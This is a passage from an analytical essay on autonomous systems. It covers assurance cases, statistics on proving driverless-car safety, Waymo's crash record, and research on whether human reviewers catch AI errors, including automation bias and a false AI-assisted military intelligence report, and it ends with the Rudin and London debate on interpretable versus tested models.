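The team then uses these lists to assess justice. No group may bear only risk. If pedestrians would gain almost nothing, the operator has to increase their benefit or compensate them, and if it cannot correct such an imbalance, it should not launch the service. The team also asks whether the service would deepen existing inequality, for instance by being useless to disabled passengers or by driving out cheaper transport that poorer residents rely on. Finally, experts and representatives of those affected weigh their intuitions, ethical principles and the practical facts against one another until they reach a plan everyone can accept. They might agree to the taxis only if the council publishes air-quality figures and the operator pays to retrain taxi drivers.

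Porter and colleagues give transparency a supporting role and do not treat it as a good in itself. People cannot judge the claims about benefit, harm, autonomy and justice unless they know how the machine works and why its makers made the decisions they did. Porter and colleagues also warn that too much information can distract people from what a developer is doing.

The pattern is a template that had not yet been tried on a real system. The paper acknowledges that nobody has settled how to measure losses of privacy or autonomy, or whether the case should include the people who mine the metals and those who will live with the environmental damage. A company that uses the pattern has to ask who would be hurt, but the pattern gives no way to weigh a shorter journey for one person against a slightly higher chance of injury for another.

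### The 275-million-mile problem

Even the most familiar safety claim, that driverless cars will kill no more people than human drivers do, is very hard to prove in advance. In 2013 the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without killing anyone to show that its rate was no worse.

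If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, one needs enough miles to make that chance 5% or less. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, so

n = 3.0 / r = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

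The 275-million-mile test assumes that no one dies, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even a good car will usually fail the test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has about a 22% chance.

Taken literally, the demand for proof before use requires evidence that only use can provide, because no company can drive far enough on test tracks. The usual solution is to start with limited use and expand it as the evidence grows. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes an analysis by Bishop and colleagues, who consider this "confidence bootstrapping" inevitable and propose a statistical method for limiting the risk during the expansion. The assurance case before launch then has to justify only the next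 small step. It can use simulations, track tests and data on less serious crashes, which are common enough to study much sooner.

### Waymo's record

The largest published record of this kind comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page whose latest figures Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The page compares them with human drivers in the same places:

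| Crashes | Waymo (approx.) | Expected of human drivers (approx.) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The first two rows of counts follow from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals for its overall rates and says the reductions are statistically significant. If we treat the human figure as exact, three serious crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. The range for all injuries is narrower, about 79% to 85%, because there are far more crashes to count.

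The advantage varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Its total is just short of 275 million miles, which would be enough only if none of those miles had involved a death.

Waymo's researchers did most of this work. The method comes from papers by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that Waymo lists among its publications, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The papers passed peer review, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations. The reinsurer Swiss Re has done two studies that compare insurance claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under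 Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the larger one, which found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Swiss Re's work is useful corroboration from different data, but it is not fully independent, because three of the six people who wrote its earlier study also wrote papers with Kusano and Scanlon.

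The mileage is harder to check. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) note that it comes from Waymo's own reports, that no national rule requires companies to disclose it, and that Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at the mix of crash types among the crashes that companies must report to the federal regulator. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The results agree in direction with Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix cannot show how often cars crash.

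The comparison also leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. If Waymo cannot get a police report, it marks the crash as "unknown" in the serious-injury category, and with only three crashes counted, a few unknowns could matter. Analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Hawkins (2026), a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. For example, a taxi that blocks an ambulance may cause a patient's death without hitting anything.

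None of this seems likely to explain away a reduction as large as 82%. Some of the missing adjustments would probably make Waymo's record look better, since people fail to report many minor crashes and Waymo must report nearly all of its own. It is fair to conclude that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on the same city streets. This is only weak evidence about driverless cars in general, because it comes from one company.

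### Whether a lower average is enough

Fewer deaths overall can still mean more danger for some people. Imagine a city with 100 road deaths a year, 80 of them inside cars and 20 on foot. Driverless cars cut deaths inside cars to 30 but raise deaths on foot to 30. The total falls from 100 to 60, yet walking has become 50% more dangerous, and pedestrians neither agreed to this nor got a ride in exchange. Someone who considered only the total would approve. On Porter and colleagues' view, pedestrians could reasonably reject the scheme unless the city did something for them.

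The case for allowing driverless cars is much stronger when they lower the risk for every group, as Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists suggest. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, so others impose a risk on them in both cases, and each pedestrian has reason to prefer the smaller one. Because machines make different mistakes, a driverless car may still kill someone whom a human driver would have avoided, but that person's risk before the accident was also lower. This seems a good answer to the charge that nobody had the right to expose her to the risk, though her family would still be owed an explanation and compensation.

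The answer depends, however, on how finely one divides the groups. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Neither this one crash nor the 93% reduction for pedestrians as a whole shows whether the cars are better or worse around schools. Porter and colleagues would have the team ask about children specifically.

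Waiting for more evidence also harms people. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled releasing cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, compared with holding them back for years until they are much safer. In the model, early release prevented more harm. Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it counts against demanding near-certainty. It assumes that the cars are already slightly safer, which a company still has to show.

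### Updates and new settings

Waymo's software and hardware changed over the 271.3 million miles it reports, and the company pools the results because dividing them by version would leave too little data for each. The older miles are surely still evidence about a new release, since most of the system stays the same. But a small change to a learned model can alter its behaviour in ways nobody predicted, and a long record under older versions would not reveal this.

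New places raise a similar difficulty. Waymo says the cities in its data get no appreciable snow, so its record doesn't show how safely its cars drive in snow. Even among those cities, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, partly because human drivers' rate of such crashes differs so much between cities.

Waymo therefore does not rely on its crash record to decide whether a new version is safe enough. It tests each candidate against its own criteria before release, and says it uses the record afterwards to check that the process works. In one such exercise, its researchers simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The case for a new version thus depends on the track record of the process, along with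 simulations and tests of the version itself. This is a reasonable argument, and regulators treat a new batch of vaccine from an established factory the same way. But the evidence is weaker than one might assume from the headline mileage, and it gets weaker the more the new setting differs from the old ones.

### Who judges the case

The company that wants to sell a system usually writes the assurance case for it, and has an incentive to find its own argument convincing. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft shows the danger. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the manufacturer's safety case had missed serious dangers that a careful one would have caught. The people working on it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had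 flown for decades, and treated the document as paperwork. The officials and advisers who should have challenged the safety case accepted it instead.

The value of a written case therefore depends largely on the scrutiny it gets. Waymo decides for itself when its cars are ready, although it has published its criteria and had an outside body audit its remote assistance. American carmakers generally certify their own vehicles, with no federal approval before sale. Green would give the final decision to the public or its representatives. Porter and colleagues want affected groups to take part, along with an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the richest parties from dominating.

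Each possible judge of a system's safety has a weakness. Engineers at the company understand the system best but want it to succeed. A city council is accountable to residents but may not be able to tell a good test from a bad one. An expert regulator is the obvious compromise, provided that it can see the underlying data and has enough staff who do not expect to work for the company soon.

### The reply from defenders of human control

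Those who want a person to keep control can accept nearly all of this and still point out that tests will miss some situations, as they missed the ward move, and that a person on the spot may then be the only one who can notice. Several front-line staff told the Robodebt inquiry that they had seen the errors and warned their superiors. They lacked the power to stop the scheme, and giving staff like them more power might have ended it years earlier.

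The reply is strongest for weapons. A taxi company can record millions of miles of driving on the same streets, but an army cannot reproduce the conditions of a war in advance. An enemy who learns how a weapon recognises its targets will also try to fool it. Past performance is a poor guide in an actively hostile environment, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify deploying a weapon that nobody can call back.

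They can also point out that Waymo itself relies on people. Human agents don't supervise every turn, but a car can request information from one in a confusing situation. Waymo says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely.

Much of the disagreement disappears if human control is one of the things that must be proved. Porter and colleagues already include the ability to stop the car among their claims, with sub-claims that people have the time, knowledge and skill to use it. A manager who understands the system's limits and her own responsibility before signing an assurance case would also meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. Green wants governments to presume that human oversight will not work until there is evidence that it does, and to require the agency proposing it to find that evidence. He does not want them simply to remove oversight and let algorithms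 run alone.

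## Can people catch the errors of a system that is usually right?

Whether a person on the spot will notice errors that the tests missed is largely a factual question. Psychologists were studying it long before machine learning, mostly by having people monitor a reliable machine and seeing whether they noticed when it failed.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that same operator the tasks they could not automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She gave several reasons why people do them badly, and later research supports most of those reasons.

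One difficulty is that people's attention fades as they monitor a system. Bainbridge drew on experiments by Norman Mackworth, who investigated in the 1940s why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer tick round a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that.

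Rare errors are also harder to spot than common ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything seem to decide sooner that there is nothing to find, so someone supervising a system that is wrong three times in a thousand would probably miss a larger share of its errors than if it were wrong often.

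Automation bias, or checking a machine's output too little, takes two forms. People overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, or they do what the machine recommends despite evidence that it is wrong. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both in 1999, when they gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate instruments in plain view, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events.

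People also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge observed that an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may be a beginner again by the time she has to take over, which tends to be when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. A Polish study published in 2025 suggests that skill can decline within months. After doctors at four centres started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth without the AI's help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers compared the periods before and after the AI was introduced and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall.

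Finally, people may have too little time to catch errors. Bainbridge thought that a person could not check a computer's decisions as it made them if the computer weighed more factors than the person could, and did so faster. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked people as Hamas targets and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One of the magazine's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli army disputed the account and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

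### How review can make a good system worse

Besides missing the machine's errors, reviewers add errors by overruling it when it is right. With a very accurate system, the errors they add can easily outnumber the ones they fix.

In an invented example, software at a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a week and gets three wrong. A reviewer checks every decision. She catches half of the errors, which is respectable given the experiments above, but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions. On average, she fixes 1.5 errors a week and introduces about 20 new ones (2% of 997). The office ends up with more than 21 wrong decisions a week, compared with three if she approved everything without reading it.

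The general condition is simple. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides, and *k* how many times worse a missed error is than a spoiled good output. Review helps only if

k × c × e > f × (1 − e).

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, *k* is 1, and the reviewer at the benefits office has to keep her wrong overrides below about 0.15%, or three in 2,000. Few people are that accurate at tasks that require judgement.

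The same reviewer would be very useful to an office with worse software:

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Errors fixed | Good decisions spoiled | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 32 fewer mistakes |
| 40 | 20 | 19 | about 1 fewer |
| 3 | 1.5 | 20 | about 18 more |

Human review that was worth having when an office bought its software may become harmful as the software improves, even if the staff are as careful as ever. If Lavender was wrong about one target in ten, its error rate was easily high enough that a competent reviewer with enough time would have prevented many mistakes.

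However, one kind of mistake often does more harm than the other. If a wrong refusal by the software makes a family lose its home, while a wrong override only delays a payment by a week, the refusal may be 50 times worse. At the benefits office, review does more good than harm once *k* is above about 13. The office can also send claims the reviewer doubts to a second official instead of letting her reverse the decision. Most of her 20 mistakes a week would then only take up some staff time.

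She could override less often, but she would then probably catch fewer errors, because she would require stronger evidence before acting. Only about one in 14 of her overrides is correct, which gives her good reason to lose confidence. If the office tells her how each one turned out, she will learn to stop overriding the machine.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Supervising a car involves no such paperwork, and the supervisor's own safety is at stake. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a Volvo study, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car on a test track. The car steered and controlled its speed very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers who faced this, 21 (28%) crashed while looking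 at the object.

The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor the instructions prevented the crashes. Some drivers hit the object without touching the wheel. All the drivers who crashed trusted the system highly, and they apparently crashed because they expected it to deal with an object they could clearly see.

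This complicates the case for the $40 monitor in the earlier carmaker example. A camera that checked where drivers were looking would not have flagged any of these 21 people. It might still have stopped McGee, who was looking for his phone, so the Volvo figure is more an argument against relying on monitors alone than against using them. A clear request to take over seems to help. In related experiments, fewer drivers crashed when an automated system asked them to take control before they reached the same obstacle, but this works only if the system can detect that it is about to fail.

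The study is now old, and it measured drivers' responses to a single surprise on a track after half an hour in an unfamiliar car. Drivers who have used a system for a year know better how it behaves, but they have also had more time to stop worrying about it. More recent simulator work supports the same conclusion. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began responding to hazards significantly later when they supervised the car than when they drove it themselves.

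### People and AI deciding together

The best summary of the experiments that don't involve cars is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it varied a great deal. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse.

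In one of their examples, an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who know birds have some idea of when to ignore the AI, but people who judge reviews barely better than chance do not.

That seems discouraging for oversight, because an organisation usually automates a task once the machine does it better than the staff. As models improve, human involvement will presumably reduce accuracy on more tasks. But the experiments generally counted every mistake equally, whereas a hospital or an army might accept slightly lower average accuracy in return for fewer disasters. The participants also didn't work like a supervisor who lets nearly everything through and steps in only when something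 looks badly wrong. The AI systems in the analysis are much weaker than today's, so its averages are out of date, though the reason behind them probably still holds.

### Cognitive surrender

Newer experiments use chatbots, which answer in fluent prose on almost any topic. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The experiments used adapted versions of a test in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but simple algebra shows that it costs 5.

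Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, accuracy was 25 percentage points above the baseline when the AI was right and 15 points below it when the AI was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and it overrides both their intuition and deliberate reasoning.

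Surrender can be reasonable on average. If those two figures held however reliable the assistant was, using it would raise a person's average score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. But when the AI was wrong, people who could consult it did worse than people who had never seen its answer, so they offered little protection against its errors when it was needed. One precaution is to have reviewers write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, though this means doing the work twice.

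The puzzles were short, the participants had no special training, and nobody's claim or life depended on the answers. The puzzles test whether people think when they don't have to, which is only part of a paid reviewer's job.

### Reviewing software agents

A person supervising an agent that writes code or books travel has more to check than a single answer. The agent may take dozens of steps, any of which could be wrong, and it works faster than a person can read. According to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column carried by The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly begun to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The column also cites an eight-month study at an American technology company, where generative AI raised productivity but brought "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making".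 Requiring senior engineers to approve more code may therefore tire them and weaken the judgement the rule depends on.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the few large-scale figures, drawn from use of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The increase could suggest growing complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop").

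This is plausible, and may even be an improvement, since approving a long series of harmless requests is the sort of task that Mackworth's volunteers did badly. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the agent, has also said that users approve 93% of its requests for permission. Neither figure shows whether people catch the agent's errors. Users may approve 93% of requests because 93% are fine, and they may interrupt the agent because they have changed their minds about what they want. To learn whether review works, researchers would need to know which actions were mistakes, including the ones that nobody noticed.

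Independent research on how well people supervise AI agents is only beginning. RC Trust's *What happens to human oversight when AI Acts more and more Independently?* announced in November 2026 that a doctoral student at the German research centre would study how fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust affect people who oversee agents. Until such research produces results, claims about their performance rest mostly on analogy with driving and flying.

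### The false report about a Chinese ship

A recent military case shows how an AI error can get past several people. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article from September, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

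Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found out where it had come from.

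The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. A chatbot's answer is recognizable on a screen, but once it was in the standard format, the officers who read it had no obvious reason to treat it differently from a report that a person had researched. Many people were in the loop, but most of them apparently didn't know that AI had been used.

Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. It may well be, but the public evidence is thin: it all comes from anonymous sources, and one of them made the claim that the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through, and that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misread the evidence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating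 interviewed, says that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

Working conditions probably contributed. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN that the technology puts analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster, and that the government has no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Several sources also thought that younger analysts trusted the tools too readily.

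Defenders of oversight can point out that a person eventually caught the error, and that an automated chain from chatbot to boarding party would have had no such check. This supports their case, but it is unclear how strongly, because no one outside the military knows what made the officials look again. It may have been a routine check that works every time, or one officer may have happened to be suspicious.

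### Where people add accuracy

People often catch large numbers of machine errors. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers described grabbing the wheel when the car headed for a building, or braking when it began to accelerate towards a moving train. A system that makes mistakes like these keeps its supervisor alert. The interviews can't show how often drivers fail to intervene, though, because they record only what drivers noticed, and a driver may never learn of an error that did no harm.

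Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening offers better evidence. The trial, whose cancer detection results were published in 2025, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either in the usual way, by two radiologists, or with the help of AI. The AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read each low-risk scan, two read each high-risk one, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings.

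The MASAI trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, all reading real scans as part of their work. It shows that people can do better with a machine than without one when someone has thought carefully about which of them should look at what. The hospital concentrated radiologists' attention on the scans most likely to show cancer, rather than asking tired radiologists to approve 1,000 of the machine's verdicts. The trial does not show how the AI would have done alone or how often the doctors corrected it.

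Aviation is the other encouraging example. According to the *Financial Times* column, airlines have learned, partly from disasters, to train pilots in how each mode of the automation works and how it can fail, and to have them fly by hand now and then. Bainbridge had anticipated that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

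### What experiments show about professionals

A defender of oversight may object, with some justification, that students solving puzzles tell us little about a radiologist with 15 years' experience or an officer who will face an inquiry if she makes a mistake. Laboratory participants rarely know the subject well, cannot ask a colleague, and face no consequences for their errors. Professionals also have information the system lacks, such as that the hospital corridor is full of beds tonight.

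In other respects, errors are easier to catch in the laboratory than on the job. To get enough data, researchers usually make the machine fail far more often than real products do, which keeps people alert. Participants know they are being watched and may suspect a trick. They also have not spent years seeing the system get everything right while a manager pressed them to work faster.

In tests of professionals, training has reduced the problem but not removed it. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Wolfe and colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners, too, missed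 more targets when targets were rare.

But these are experiments, and the 46% is not an estimate of what happens in a clinic. A radiologist may look harder when she knows a real patient is waiting, or she may look less carefully because she has 60 more scans to read before lunch. Finding out requires measuring her performance at work, with her usual system and caseload.

### What effective oversight requires

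In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions a supervisor has to meet: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions. These conditions describe the person in her job, so they are easier to check than whether oversight is "meaningful".

Power includes being able to put a correction into effect, and to do so in time. Liu and Xu give the example of a diagnostic tool that lets a doctor dispute its conclusion but does not put her revised result into effect. The engineer whose car took four seconds to return the steering had permission to steer, but could not do so in time to help the people changing their tyre.

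To catch a system's errors, a reviewer needs information from another source. Keating writes that the US strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people on the first day of the Iran war, was probably due to outdated data in the targeting system. An officer who checked the target against the same data would have found no discrepancy. Whether the system's own explanations also help a reviewer is a separate question.

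Self-control covers whatever lets a person act on what she knows, including being rested and sober enough to pay attention. The evidence on vigilance suggests changing the job rather than the person, through shorter shifts, fewer cases, and fewer hours in which nothing happens. Intentions can go wrong in less obvious ways. A clerk whose bonus depends on closing 300 cases a day has a reason not to look for errors. An official who fears blame may override the machine whenever a case could reach the newspapers, which would raise the rate of wrong overrides.

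A supervisor can meet all four conditions and still miss things, so someone also has to measure how well she does. At many airport checkpoints, X-ray machines occasionally insert an image of a gun or a bomb into a picture of an ordinary bag, then display a notice that it was a test. This shows managers how many threats each screener catches. It also makes threats appear more often, which should help keep screeners attentive. The benefits office could similarly plant some wrong decisions among its 1,000 claims and send a sample of the reviewer's overrides to a second official. After a few months it would know roughly how many errors she catches, how many correct decisions she overrides, and whether claimants would be better off if she spent her time on something else.

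## Does making a system transparent prevent harm?

"Transparency" can mean several things, which help different people at different times. The reviewer at the benefits office might catch more errors if she could see why the software had refused a claim. The nurse with the tablet might have stopped the robots if she had known how few examples of drip stands the robots' vision model had been trained on.

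### Four things called transparency

The nurse needed disclosure, which means that a maker publishes or hands over facts about the whole system, such as what data it learned from, which tests it failed and where it should not run. Disclosure mostly serves the buyers, regulators and outside researchers who decide whether to use or allow a system, and it can prevent people from running the system in the wrong place. Operators need it too, since a pilot cannot prepare for flight software that the manufacturer left out of her manual.

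People can follow a model if it is simple enough for them to work out its result by hand, or at least to see which facts count and how much. Engineers and auditors can then find a bad rule before it hurts anybody, and the people subject to the rule can object to it. Robodebt's calculation was simple, but only people who were allowed to see it could follow it.

The reviewer wants an explanation of one output, such as "refused because the bank statements show a second income". It might help her stop a wrong decision or help the claimant contest one. Explanations of this kind do much less to prevent harm when a machine acts immediately. An explanation of why the robot treated the patient as furniture, for example, would have come too late to keep her from falling.

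Records let people reconstruct what a system detected and how it classified it, as well as who did what. They come too late to protect the person who was hurt, but they help investigators, courts and that person's family. They can also prevent later accidents if the data survive and the maker hands them over.

A company can provide any one kind of transparency without the others. It might publish 80 pages of test results for a model its own engineers cannot understand, or attach a fluent explanation to every output but keep no logs.

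### Rudin's case for models people can follow

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that her field has focused on the wrong kind of transparency. When a decision could seriously affect someone's life, she thinks developers should use a model that people can understand, instead of trying to explain one that they cannot.

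Her main objection is that the usual explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

A model built to explain another can mislead even if it imitates the original accurately. For example, a model might predict from age and criminal record whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone. A defendant might then read that he is high-risk because he is black, although the original model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it built an approximation of COMPAS and claimed that COMPAS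 depended on race.

Her alternative to COMPAS is a model that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for three groups, and no arrest for everyone else:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

According to Rudin, a model with three rules is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors and a secret formula. Using so many factors also introduces errors. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%). A judge can check the three rules in seconds and see that they ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it.

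She suggests that the law should forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when there is an equally accurate model that people can understand. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate an understandable model is.

### London's case for testing

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument against requiring systems to be transparent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have given patients lithium for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argued that they were right to do so because there was good evidence that the drugs worked.

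Explanations have sometimes misled doctors badly. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. It took clinical trials to show that the theory was false. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, as they often do in medicine, they should care more about careful tests of a system's accuracy than about how it works. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because doctors can understand it, some patients will die of diseases that the more accurate one would have caught.

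So that hospitals don't trust black boxes blindly, he wants regulators to approve each system for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific illness. Developers would first have to test the system on data from varied settings, then in trials that measure what happens to patients.

### Where Rudin and London part

London assumes that the most powerful methods gain accuracy by becoming harder to understand. Rudin disagrees when the data are meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of convictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different methods performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Being able to understand the models helped much more than the choice of method, because it exposed mistakes in the data that her team could then correct.

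Rudin's and London's recommendations conflict less than they appear to. Rudin would ban a black box only if a model that people can follow is equally accurate, and London has little reason to prefer the black box in that case. Rudin's ban does not cover a more accurate black box, although she says she has never come across a high-stakes decision that needed one.

Rudin and London also disagree about whether testing a model finds the flaws that reading its rules would reveal. In one of Rudin's examples, a neural network that read X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine. Like the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves, it could pass its tests and then do badly at a hospital that used its equipment differently. London would respond by testing in more hospitals. This works if the testers happen to include a hospital where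 the equipment is used differently, whereas someone who can see the rule can find the flaw without testing there.

Both sides can cite a well-known example from the 1990s, when researchers including Rich Caruana were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A simple model trained on hospital records included a rule that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers chose not to use it because they could not tell what similar rules it had learned. Rudin's supporters can say that people noticed the problem only because one of the models was readable. London replies that the rule correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care, which nobody had tested it for. He also worries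 that people who can read a model will be more likely to mistake its patterns for causes.

Rudin seems to have the better case for courts and benefits offices, where the data are mostly simple facts and a model people can follow may be just as accurate. London has the better case for vision systems because nobody has a short set of rules for recognising a drip stand in a video, although Rudin thinks developers can make vision models partly interpretable. The hospital therefore has to rely mainly on testing its robots and keeping them slow.

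*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, includes the reply that an accurate model does not guarantee healthier patients, partly because doctors respond differently to software than to their own judgement. This is true and a reason to run the kind of trial London recommends, but it supports explanations only if they improve how doctors respond.

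### Whether people are owed reasons

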